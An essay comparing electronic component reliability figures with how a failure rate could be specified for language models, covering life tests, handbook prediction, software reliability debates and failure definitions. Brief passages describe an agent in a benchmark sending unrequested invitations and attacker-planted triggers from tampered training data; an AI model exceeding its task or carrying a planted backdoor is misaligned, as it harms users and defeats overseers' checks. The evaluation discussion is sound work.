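# Specifying the reliability of language models, compared with component reliability data

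## What a component reliability figure states and how it is obtained

Reliability engineering studies how often products fail, and under what conditions. Its best-known figure is the failure rate that a manufacturer publishes for an electronic part, along with the conditions under which it holds and a level of statistical confidence. Altera's *MTTF/MTBF/FIT Rates of MAX® 10 FPGAs*, a support answer about a family of programmable chips, gives a minimal example: 18.5 FIT at a junction temperature of 70°C, with 60% confidence. One FIT is one failure in a billion device-hours, and the junction temperature is the temperature inside the chip.

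A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and many companies now build one into their products much as they would a chip from an outside supplier. A reliability figure for the model, like the one for a chip, would need to include a failure rate, which requires an agreed definition of a failed answer. It would also need to include the conditions (whose questions, on what subjects, to which version, with which settings) and a confidence level based on a test. All of this is harder to supply for a model than for a chip. But the chip's figure is also much less certain than it looks, and a fair comparison requires knowing how engineers obtain it.

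### Hours, demands and the constant rate

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period or number of uses under stated conditions. The failure rate, λ (lambda), is the number of failures per unit of operating time. If a million components run for 1,000 hours each and five of them fail, the rate is five failures per billion device-hours, or 5 FIT.

That sum treats a million parts running for 1,000 hours as equivalent to 1,000 parts running for a million hours. The two are equivalent only if a part's chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on its age. Engineers call this the constant-rate or exponential model, because under it the probability that a part survives to time t is

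R(t) = e^(−λt)

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is then 1/λ. It describes a population of components during its working life, though people often misread it as the lifespan of a single component. A rate of 12 FIT corresponds to an MTBF of about 83 million hours, or 9,500 years. No chip will last that long, but if 10,000 such chips run for a year, about one will fail.

The failure rate of real parts changes as they age. The usual model is the bathtub curve, in which the rate starts high while manufacturing defects show up, falls to a long flat stretch called the useful life, and rises again as parts wear out. *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024), an Aerospace Corporation guide for builders of American satellites, traces the curve to a seventeenth-century table of human mortality;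 electronics engineers adopted it for vacuum tubes in the 1940s and 1950s. Published failure rates apply only to the flat stretch, on the assumption that the maker's testing has already removed the early failures and that the equipment will be retired before its parts wear out.

Failures per hour is a sensible measure for a part that is powered all day. An airbag does nothing for years and then has to work once, so engineers rate equipment like it by the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is one use that either meets the requirement or does not. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, sets targets in both units. Analog Devices' *Know Your Safety Application Notes* (2025) lists the targets for a safety function at the third of four levels as between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour if it works continuously, or between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ per demand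 if it is rarely used. The two scales agree at about one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁴.

The natural reliability figure for a language model is failures per demand, because a model runs only when someone sends it a request. Failures per hour would mostly measure traffic, since a busy service may handle a million requests in an hour and a quiet one none.

### A life test worked through

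Suppose a maker wants to show that a chip's failure rate is no higher than 12 FIT. If 1,000 chips with exactly that rate ran at normal temperature, the first failure would take more than nine years to arrive on average. So makers run the chips hot. In a high-temperature operating life test, the chips typically work for 1,000 hours at 125°C, and the maker converts those hours into a larger number of hours at a normal temperature, usually 55°C. The conversion uses the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up chemical and physical processes:

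A = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here A is the acceleration factor, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), both temperatures are in kelvin, and Eₐ is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the failure process responds to heat. With the usual Eₐ of 0.7 electronvolts, A is about 78, so one hour in the oven counts as about 78 hours in use.

Now put 1,000 parts through 1,000 hours, and let none of them fail. The test has accumulated a million device-hours at 125°C, equivalent to 78 million at 55°C. Dividing zero failures by 78 million hours gives a failure rate of zero, which nobody believes. What the test can support is an upper confidence bound, a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed given the results and the assumptions. If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). For 60% confidence, one looks for the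 λ at which that chance has dropped to 40%:

λ = −ln(0.40) / 78,000,000 = 0.916 / 78,000,000, or about 12 FIT

For 95% confidence, the chance has to drop to 5%, so the numerator becomes 2.996 and the bound is about 38 FIT. The figure has more than tripled for the same parts and the same test because the required confidence is higher.

When some parts do fail, the general formula is

λ = χ² / (2 × N × H × A)

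where N is the number of parts, H the hours each one ran, and χ² the value of the chi-squared distribution at the chosen confidence level with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom, f being the number of failures. With f = 0 it reduces to the sum above. A single failure in the same test would raise the 60% bound from 12 to about 26 FIT.

The industry conventionally uses the lenient end of this range. JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, sets out the arithmetic in *Methods for Calculating Failure Rates in Units of FITs* (2021), which covers only failure mechanisms with a constant rate. Texas Instruments' *Reliability calculators* gives 60% as the typical confidence level for the chi-squared calculation of defective parts per million, and Altera's figure uses the same level. Analog Devices publishes its rates at both 60% and 90%, and notes that functional safety work often calls for 70%.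 A 60% level is weak assurance, because parts whose true failure rate equalled the published bound would pass the test without a failure four times in ten.

Xilinx's *Device Reliability Report* (2022) follows this convention. For the Versal family, its newest chips at the time, Xilinx tested 312 devices for a total equivalent to 1,006,531 hours at 125°C. None failed, and the published figure is 12 FIT at 60% confidence and 55°C, almost the same as in the worked example. No devices failed in any of the sixteen families of programmable chip in the same table, and their published figures all lie between 8 and 12 FIT. When the results are grouped by manufacturing process, the older 90-nanometre chips have a figure of 2 FIT, one-sixth of Versal's. This difference arises because Xilinx had accumulated 7.5 million test hours on the older process and one million on the newer, so it is not evidence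 that the older chips are more reliable.

The published figure is therefore an upper bound that depends on the size of the test. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* warns that small samples produce artificially high FIT values. AMD, which now owns Xilinx, still bases its figures on roughly a million device-hours per factory, according to its *Reliability Monitor Program* (2025). A million device-hours without a failure yields about 12 FIT, whatever the chip.

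The stated conditions matter just as much. Altera's 18.5 FIT is higher than Xilinx's 12, but Altera gives its figure for 70°C. Converted to 55°C with the same equation and activation energy, it falls to about 6 FIT. The activation energy is also an assumption. Xilinx uses 0.58 electronvolts for one older type of memory. Using that value instead of 0.7 in the worked example lowers the acceleration factor from 78 to about 37, which doubles the bound to 25 FIT for the same test results.

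Reliability figures also differ in which failures they count. A controlled laboratory test produces no failures from electrical overstress, such as a voltage surge from a careless installation, whereas the Siemens SN 29500 tables include them because they are based on parts returned from the field. Analog Devices publishes three FIT values for one of its chips, each from a different method. Xilinx lists separately the rate at which stray radiation flips bits in memory. It estimates 20 FIT per megabit for one kind of memory on the Versal chips, so the upset rate for a single megabit is higher than the life-test ceiling on the failure rate of the entire chip. Counting these upsets separately is reasonable, since a flipped bit does no permanent damage and often no harm at all, but a buyer who reads only the headline figure will not know about them.

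### Handbook prediction

Often there is no test to consult, because the equipment exists only as a drawing. For that case engineers turn to handbooks of failure rates. The most influential is the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment*, which everyone calls by its number, MIL-HDBK-217. In its 1965 edition it gave one rate for every integrated circuit, 0.4 failures per million hours, or 400 FIT. Later editions start from a base rate for the type of part and multiply it by adjustment factors. For a common kind of transistor the formula is

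λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

where λb is the base rate and the π factors stand for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality of manufacture and environment. A hypothetical transistor with a base rate of 2 FIT, a temperature factor of 3, an environment factor of 5 and everything else at 1 would come out at 30 FIT. The engineer does this for every part on the list and, in the simplest case, adds the results to get a rate for the equipment.

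The factors come from statistics rather than physics. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), an appendix to a National Research Council volume on the reliability of US defence systems, describes the procedure. The compilers collect records of field failures, note each part's type, packaging, temperature and so on, and fit a regression that expresses the failure rate in terms of those variables. They include incomplete records because data are too scarce to discard any.

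Telcordia SR-332, which began at Bell Communications Research, is the telecommunications industry's adaptation of the handbook. Its formula is similar, multiplying a base rate by factors for quality, stress and temperature, but it accounts for environment at the level of a whole unit. It improves on the handbook by giving an upper 90% confidence value and by letting the user combine the tabulated rate with data from life tests or the field. The prediction gives more weight to these data as they accumulate.

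A predicted rate is hard to interpret on its own because several prediction methods are in use, and the standard IEEE 1413 is meant to address this. The current edition, IEEE (2026), published in June, requires a prediction to include enough information about its inputs, assumptions, data sources, methods and uncertainties for a reader to judge the risk of relying on it. It does not recommend a method. The preceding edition, IEEE (2010), became inactive in March 2021, so the standard had no active version for about five years. The 2010 table of contents is still a useful checklist, with separate clauses for the identity of the item, the intended uses of the result, the method, the inputs, the definition and value of each metric, the uncertainties and limitations, and the statistical confidence. The standard covers only hardware, but none of these items is specific to hardware, and a datasheet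 for a language model could start from the same headings.

Peter and colleagues checked five methods against the standard's criteria and found that MIL-HDBK-217 identifies neither the sources of uncertainty in its results nor their confidence levels. Telcordia SR-332 identifies both. Of the five, only FIDES, a French method, identifies the failure modes and mechanisms.

The handbook is also old. Revision F dates from December 1991, and its last technical update from February 1995. In 2022 the US military validated it in a one-page notice but did not update its contents. On the cover of the 1991 edition, the Department of Defense told readers that the handbook was for guidance only and that they should not cite it as a requirement, but contracts cited it anyway. In a 2008 survey that Peter and colleagues report, 80% of respondents still used it. Kosinski and colleagues describe it as still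 a common way to show compliance with satellite contracts, although they also say the industry knows its failure rates are wrong. The alternatives are somewhat newer. Kosinski and colleagues date the fourth issue of SR-332 to 2016, the latest version of 217Plus (a successor to the military handbook that has never officially replaced it) to 2015, and the latest FIDES guide to 2022.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has since added a table of generic failure rates, *Electric components* (2025), for organisations with no data of their own. IEC cautions in it that a failure rate is "not an intrinsic and immutable property" of equipment, since maintenance, operators, measurement methods and differing definitions of failure all affect it. IEC ranks the user's own data first as a source of failure rates, then the manufacturer's data, then handbooks. Kosinski and colleagues give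 a similar order for satellites, with data from orbit first, then life tests on the ground, then handbooks.

### How the predictions held up

Peter and colleagues tabulate fourteen devices, from disk drives to aircraft engine controls, for which earlier studies had both an MTBF predicted from a handbook and one measured in service. The ratio of measured to predicted MTBF ranges from 0.54, for an aircraft audio selector, to 12.2, for a yaw damper. The measured MTBF was higher than predicted for twelve of the fourteen devices.

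For military systems the error goes the other way. In 2013, US Army analysts surveyed agencies across the Department of Defense and compared contractors' predictions with the results of tests and field use. The predicted MTBF exceeded the demonstrated MTBF in every case, by a factor of 1.2 to 218. Because the handbooks' errors vary in both size and direction, users can't correct for them or safely assume that a handbook figure is at least conservative.

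The critique is partisan. It was written by researchers at a University of Maryland centre that promotes a rival approach, called physics of failure, which models the processes that break a part. The text also sometimes overstates its data. It says that office computers lasted three orders of magnitude longer than predicted, but its own table gives ratios of 7.5 and 11.8. The table's figures are the ones to rely on, and they still show that the predictions were far off.

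In a 1987 trial of a new army radio, nine vendors' sets each had a predicted MTBF and later an observed one.

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

Vendors D and E had identical predictions, but D's radio lasted twelve times as long. The best radio, F's, had only the fourth-best prediction. The predictions differ by a factor of less than four from worst to best, while the observed values differ by a factor of 135. The rank correlation between predicted and observed values is 0.54, and a buyer who picked the highest prediction would have got the second-best radio. But with only nine vendors, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

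Predictions can also fail when engineers apply a model to components its data didn't cover. When they applied a model for 4-kilobit memory chips to the new 64-kilobit chips, it gave a mean time between failures of 13 seconds. The model was a regression based on how failure rates rose with complexity among existing chips, and that relationship did not hold for the new ones. The compilers revised the handbook in 1979 to address the problem, and had to revise it again less than three years later.

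Peter and colleagues give several reasons for the poor record, and they put the most weight on the assumption of a constant failure rate. Test data from the early 1960s already showed failure rates that fell with time, but defenders of the model explained the results away. A simpler reason, that most failures no longer come from parts, may matter more for whole systems. In two surveys they cite, parts accounted for 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems, and the rest came from design, manufacturing, software, management and other causes. A sum over parts omits all of those. It also omits systematic failures, which a design fault causes whenever the same conditions recur and which include all software failures.

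Defenders of the handbooks largely concede the point about accuracy. One of them wrote in 1990 that MIL-HDBK-217 "is not intended to predict field reliability". They defend it as a common basis for comparing competing designs, which is one of its stated purposes. Kosinski and colleagues likewise treat a calculated rate as a figure of merit for choosing between options rather than a forecast. An engineer who has to decide between two circuit layouts next week has no field data on either, so a low-effort method that applies the same rules to both has some value.

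The radio trial counts against this defence because the predictions ranked competitors badly, and the 2013 survey also found that they could not support comparisons between systems. Peter and colleagues conclude that the handbook is useless for comparing designs, which seems to go slightly further than their evidence. Both studies compared equipment across different makers or different systems, where differences in design skill and workmanship could outweigh any difference in parts. Neither study covered a team's choice between two versions of its own board, where most of those factors stay fixed and the predictions may still be useful.

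### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, by training the model on text, and then fixes them. Given some text, the model uses the weights to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Each computation depends on the tokens already there, so a different choice near the start can lead to a quite different answer.

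The choice of token usually involves chance. If the model gives one token a probability of 70% and another 20%, the software will normally pick them in roughly those proportions, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours more likely tokens; at zero it always picks the most likely one. Because of sampling, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, even though nothing has broken.

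A model's prompt, the text it continues, normally begins with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the company that runs the product. Besides the user's question, the prompt may include the earlier conversation, documents from a search, or the results of tools such as a calculator or a program the model has just run. Many current models also write out lengthy reasoning before the answer. Separate filters may block a request or a reply. Developers also release new versions, sometimes under an existing name, so a customer who changes nothing may still end up with different weights.

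The service configuration consists of the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, tools, filters and serving software, which together determine how the deployed model behaves. It corresponds to the part number on a chip's datasheet. Two firms that say they use the same model may run quite different configurations, so a failure rate measured on one configuration may not hold for the other.

For a language model, the closest counterpart of temperature and voltage is the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands that a given group of users makes. Physical stress does not matter to the model's answers, but questions vary from one user to another, and a model that rarely fails for one group may fail often for another. Copies of a model's weights are identical and do not wear out, so there is no ageing process for an oven to speed up.

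## Whether software, and a language model, can have a failure rate

A chip's failure rate mostly reflects random failures, which come from physical wear or chance damage and occur at different times in identical parts. Software has only systematic failures, which come from faults in its design. Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether a probability can describe such failures. The question also applies to language models because they are software.

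### The case against a rate

The aviation industry has largely declined to give software a failure rate. Makers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C, which sets development and checking tasks for each of several assurance levels. RTCA, the American body that publishes it, warns that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". RTCA also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from features of the development, such as the structure of the code, because it had no confidence in their results. Both statements rule out only inferring a rate from the development process. They leave open whether software has a failure rate that somebody could measure by running it.

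Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software's reliability can only be 1 or 0. Mechanical parts corrode, fatigue and vary in manufacture, which statistics describe well, but software does none of these. Their detailed argument is more careful. It concerns the Bernoulli process, the model behind most statistical claims about software. In this model, each run has two possible outcomes and the same chance of failure, as in a series of coin tosses. Daniels and Tudor accept the two outcomes but think the constant chance is usually unwarranted. They allow an exception for very simple software that keeps no state between runs, such as an interlock built from pure logic. Their objection is therefore to an assumption that often fails, which is a weaker complaint than calling a software failure rate a category mistake.

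What they want instead is careful development and, wherever practicable, mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The aviation record is their main evidence. Some 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and no investigation had put the loss of an aircraft in passenger service down to DO-178B or DO-178C software failing to implement its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. (Tudor's company develops proof tools, so he has an interest in this conclusion.)

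At present, nobody can prove a language model correct. A proof needs a specification to compare the program with. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's word-for-word adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that in machine learning the choice of training data takes the place of a written specification, and that the resulting parameters are often too complex for people to understand or verify. If statistical testing is also unsound for a language model, little is left to support a reliability claim.

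### The case for a rate

Bev Littlewood, a statistician at City University in London, has spent much of his career arguing that software can have a failure rate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), he calls the contrast between random and systematic failures very misleading. "Systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, and that step is determined, since the same input gives the same failure. But a user's experience also depends on when an input that triggers the fault next occurs, which nobody knows in advance.

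Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set this out mathematically. In slightly simplified notation, let P(d) be the share of demands that consist of input d, which is the operational profile, and let F(d) be 1 if the program fails on d and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure on demand is then

p = Σ P(d) × F(d)

The program fixes F, and the randomness comes entirely from P. For example, an invoicing program might fail on every amount over a million euros. A wholesaler who writes one such invoice in 10,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, while a corner shop that uses the same program but never writes one has a failure probability of zero. If successive demands are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that the first failure comes on demand k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. The average wait is 1/p demands, or 10,000 invoices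 for the wholesaler.

Daniels and Tudor know this argument and still reject the conclusion, so the question is whether p stays constant in practice. The statisticians are quite strict about this too. Ladkin and Littlewood require an assessor to show that the program is deterministic, that it carries nothing over from one demand to the next, that every failure has been detected, and that future inputs will have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

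Ladkin and Littlewood find IEC 61508 too lax about the statistical evaluation of software. The standard accepts such evaluation in Annex D of part 7, which is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The annex includes a table showing how much failure-free use would support each safety level. Ladkin and Littlewood call its information sparse and sometimes misleading, and assessors have told them that many developers just want to plug in their numbers. They describe a client who has 100 million failure-free hours on record for an operating system. Everything the system receives between start-up and shut-down counts as a single input, and a sequence that long will almost never occur twice. They cannot see how the client could show that future use will match the record.

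The two camps would therefore reject many of the same claims. They differ more over what to do when there is no good estimate of the failure rate. Littlewood complains that readers of DO-178B, the previous edition of the aviation standard, can only assume that following its procedures is enough to justify a claim of one failure in a billion flight hours. He finds no evidence that it is. Even extensive data on a development process would describe the average product of that process, and any one product may be worse.

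Calculating a system's reliability requires a figure for its software, even if no one has estimated one. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Engineers commonly enter an absurdly small figure for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, and the program and its backup fail independently, both fail with probability 10⁻⁴. This is ten times C's figure, so the effort to improve C has gone into the wrong part.

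### Why a count of faults is not a rate

The number of faults in a piece of software is a poor measure of its reliability, as an IBM study that E. N. Adams published in 1984 shows. Adams analysed problem reports for nine large software products and sorted the faults by how long each would take, on average, to cause a failure. The first three columns below give his results for the first product, as reprinted by Littlewood. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that every fault causes failures at the average rate for its class and that the rates can be added together.

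| Mean time to a failure (months) | In years | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 5,000 | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 19,000 | 1,600 | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 6,000 | 500 | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 1,900 | 160 | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 600 | 50 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 190 | 16 | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 60 | 5 | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 | 1.6 | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About a third of the faults would each show up once in 5,000 years of use, and the share is similar for the other eight products. Fixing all of these rare faults would cut the fault count by a third and the failures by less than 1%. Fixing the 1.9% of faults in the bottom two rows would remove about two-thirds of the failures.

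Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the lesson to language models. A collection of prompts that make a model fail is like a list of bugs. It helps the developer, but nobody can estimate a failure probability from it without knowing how often users send such prompts. The same is true of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Their compilers often choose hard tasks to expose weaknesses, and Zhao regards such benchmarks as closer to fault-finding than to a test of reliability in use.

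### The objections, applied to a language model

Daniels and Tudor support their case with examples. Some of these are less persuasive when the software is a language model, and others become more serious.

The first objection is that software can have hidden state. Suppose a program adds one to a counter on every run, and the counter can't hold a number above 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, so a long record without failures is no evidence that the next run will succeed. Ladkin and Littlewood reply that many safety programs return to a fixed starting state after each use. If a program keeps data from one use to the next, the assessor can treat the whole sequence of inputs since the last reset as one input.

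This objection is weaker for a language model on its own, because its weights are fixed and the earlier conversation goes back in with the prompt. If each demand is a whole conversation that starts from nothing, the model fits Ladkin and Littlewood's scheme well. Defining a demand this way also addresses a related complaint from Daniels and Tudor, that a million copies running for an hour are weak evidence about one copy running for a million hours. A thousand short chats are likewise weak evidence about a very long one, but sampling whole conversations at their usual lengths at least includes the long ones. Many services, however, keep state outside the weights, such as saved notes about a user or a shared store of documents. Zhao warns that failures can then come in groups, so 2,000 responses may provide much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

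The next objection is that a program's environment can change. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin and Littlewood take this danger seriously and give another example. A developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning in any way, but when the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore demand very high assurance that no such hidden influence exists, which amounts to admitting that statistics can't detect one.

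For a language model the problem is worse, because the right answer can change while the model stays the same. A model that correctly names a country's prime minister will be wrong once someone else takes office, unless it has a search tool, in which case its answer depends on the search results. TR 5469 lists this kind of drift among the long-term risks of AI systems, because training data reflect conditions at the time of training. A failure probability for a language model therefore needs a date, and probably an expiry date.

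The objection that defects cluster is less convincing. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no known defects. Once a tester finds one defect in a component, more are likely to be nearby, and Daniels and Tudor know of no failure model that takes this into account. But the probability of failure on demand doesn't depend on where in the code the faults lie. The formula adds up the shares of all failing inputs, and if testers draw their demands independently from the operational profile, the results still behave like tosses of one biased coin. The objection does hold when the draws are not independent, for instance when a hundred test questions come from the same user or concern the same contract. Testers can easily do this by accident with a language model, because its weak areas are subjects and kinds of task rather than pieces of code.

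There is no real dispute that a reliability result does not automatically carry over to a changed version. Daniels and Tudor hold that a result applies only to the version tested, on the same hardware, and that testing must start again after any change unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Littlewood likewise recommends treating a corrected program as a new one in safety work, because there is no limit to the damage a bad correction can do.

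Reliability evidence is harder to carry over from one version to the next for a language model than for conventional software. A programmer who corrects one routine can often argue that the rest of the program is untouched. Retraining a model doesn't allow this argument because, as TR 5469 points out, data added to reduce one risk also affect the measures already in place against other risks. Zhao mentions statistical methods for carrying evidence between versions, but using them requires some reason to believe that the versions behave alike.

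The last objection, and probably the most important one for a language model, is that the software's use may change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, and what Daniels and Tudor describe as a small change in operational profile had catastrophic results. The statisticians Ladkin and Littlewood agree about the danger and insist that the future input distribution must be identical to the tested one. They illustrate the point with a program that has a hidden maintenance mode. If the new use matches the old one except for a single rare input, and that input switches on the maintenance mode, the program will fail at a rate that could not be predicted from the old record.

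No public chatbot can meet that condition, since anyone can type anything and habits change. But the damage from a mismatch has a limit. If a fraction ε of future demands falls outside the tested profile, and the rest follow it exactly, then

p_new ≤ (1 − ε) × p + ε

because the unfamiliar demands can at worst all fail. Suppose one demand in 10,000 switches on the maintenance mode. That ruins a claim of one failure in a million, but a claim of one failure in a hundred barely moves. Strict identity matters for the ultra-reliable systems that Ladkin and Littlewood had in mind. A language model with a claimed failure probability of a few percent can tolerate small departures from the tested profile, although somebody still has to estimate ε, and a shift of 20% in what people ask would swamp the claim.

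This reasoning does not apply to a trigger that an attacker has planted, because the attacker decides when it appears, so past frequencies don't predict future ones. Daniels and Tudor point out that an attacker can choose conditions that no ordinary test will meet, and TR 5469 describes a similar danger from tampered training data.

### What sampling adds

In all of this F(d) is either 0 or 1, because Ladkin and Littlewood restrict their mathematics to deterministic programs. A language model that samples its tokens breaks the condition, but the repair is simple. Replace F(d) with q(d), the probability that the model fails on input d, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

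p = Σ P(d) × q(d)

If each demand is drawn independently from the profile and each answer is sampled independently, the outcomes again form a Bernoulli process. Sampling adds a second source of chance, which if anything strengthens the case for a failure rate, because even someone who knew the next prompt exactly could not say whether the answer would be right.

Two models with the same average p can fail in different ways. Suppose each fails on 5% of demands. The first has a 5% chance of failing on every question, just as each of a batch of identical resistors has the same chance of failing in the next hour. The second always fails on one question in twenty and never on the others, like a classical program. Asking each question once cannot distinguish them. If a question is repeated after a failure, the first model fails again 5% of the time, while the second fails every time. Taking the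 majority of three answers reduces the first model's failure probability to about 0.7%, even if its wrong answers always agree with each other, but doesn't improve the second. Running 100 questions ten times each yields 1,000 independent trials of the first model, but only 100 of the second.

Real language models fall somewhere between a model that is equally likely to fail on every input and a classical program, which always fails on some inputs and never on others. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. The first kind of model would have scored about the same on both, so the failure probability must depend substantially on the input. Sampling makes the edges of the clusters of failing inputs less sharp, so the model fails nearly always on some questions and only occasionally on others. At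 temperature zero, the model behaves much like the classical program.

The distinction between random and systematic failure was already unclear before language models existed. Littlewood notes that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on unrecorded conditions, such as what other programs on the same computer were doing. He also notes that some design faults in hardware only make it very vulnerable to stress, so a systematic cause produces failures at irregular times.

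### Where the safety standards stand

The standards bodies have begun to treat AI as a separate case. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, dates from January 2024, and BSI, the British standards body, still lists it as current. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its position on failure rates is close to Littlewood's. The report says that many trained systems are deterministic when they run, but engineers typically describe their performance statistically because the range of inputs is so large. For a given input distribution, they can't obtain a hard upper limit on the error rate, but they can obtain a confidence interval on the maximum error, provided the test data are similar enough to the inputs the system will receive in use.

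The report advises testers to include rare but serious events in proportion to their risk instead of their actual frequency. This is sensible for finding dangerous faults, but the raw share of failures in such a test is no longer the probability of failure on demand. To estimate that probability, testers would have to weight the results back to the real frequencies, as Zhao explains for tests that deliberately seek out failures.

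The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can satisfy existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully satisfy them, but additional methods can make up the difference. For class III, no known methods are sufficient. According to the report, deep-learning models, which include language models, are likely to fall mostly into class II or III. A general-purpose language model looks like class III for most safety functions, because so little of its behaviour can be specified in advance.

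A successor that sets requirements, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is still unfinished. According to the German project record, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The ISO/IEC project listing shows that part 3, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

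IEC 61508 is close to a third edition. Voting on parts 1, 3 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026, but the listings still show them as in development, so the 2010 edition remains current. In part 7, IEC has revised Annex D, the statistical annex that Ladkin and Littlewood criticised, adding explanations and examples for software "proven in use". In part 3, IEC has brought requirements for such software into the main text and extended them to the two highest levels, which will give a record of past use a firmer place in the standard.

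On AI, the new edition mostly refers to outside guidance, and IEC lists a clarification of scope with such references among the changes to part 1. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft of part 1 that the British standards body BSI circulated for comment, covers class I software, and class II in combination with TS 22440. It does not list class III, but BSI's matching draft for software, *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, names all three classes. This difference will have to be resolved in the published text. Under a note in the part 1 draft, safety integrity levels, the standard's graded reliability targets, can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so the processors running a language model could have a safety integrity level even if the model itself could not.

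## What counts as a failure and how it is judged

A test engineer decides whether a chip has failed by measuring a property, such as leakage current, and comparing the reading with a limit in the datasheet. The limit is a number and the meter is accurate, so two engineers will almost always agree. Language models usually have no such limit, so somebody has to write down what counts as a failure, and then a rule, a person or another model has to judge the outputs. Either step can change the measured error rate by more than the difference between two competing models.

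### What replaces the limit

Defining a failure starts with setting the boundaries of the task. Zhao's example is a customer-support model that handles billing disputes, where one demand is a whole conversation. The conversation begins when a customer raises a new dispute and ends when the model answers adequately, the model hands over to staff, the customer gives up, or the number of turns reaches a cap. The specification must state whether a handover is acceptable and how to count customers who give up, because testers who disagree on these points will get different failure rates from the same logs.

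Zhao's example of a reliability claim counts only failures of severity 3 or higher, which might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details, or telling a customer that a dispute is settled when it isn't. An awkward phrase would get a lower grade. The buyer accepts the service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of failures of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5% per conversation. The threshold is invented, but the form is close to what a datasheet needs. Combining the severity grades into one score loses information. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation.

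If the model can act, such as by sending messages or changing records, the criterion must also cover actions nobody requested. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks designed around this problem. In one, a user asks an agent to move a review meeting to 11 am, and the agent also sends unrequested invitations to the external partners on the guest list. A check that only confirmed the meeting had moved would miss the invitations.

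Finally, the definition has to cover refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers tried Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strong safeguards, it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The substitute's answer should count when reliability is measured for a customer, because it is part of the service, but not when a researcher is comparing models.

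### Three error rates from twenty answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benchmark's four grades with a question whose answer is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

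Suppose a model answers twenty such questions and gets 12 correct, 1 partially correct and 3 incorrect, with 4 not attempted.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything short of a correct answer | 8 | 20 questions | 40% |
| An incorrect answer | 3 | 20 questions | 15% |
| An incorrect answer, counting only attempted questions | 3 | 16 answers | 19% |

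All three figures are defensible. The 40% suits an unattended service, where a customer who gets no answer has not been served. The 15% suits a help desk where staff handle the questions the model declines. The 19% suits a reader who has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it.

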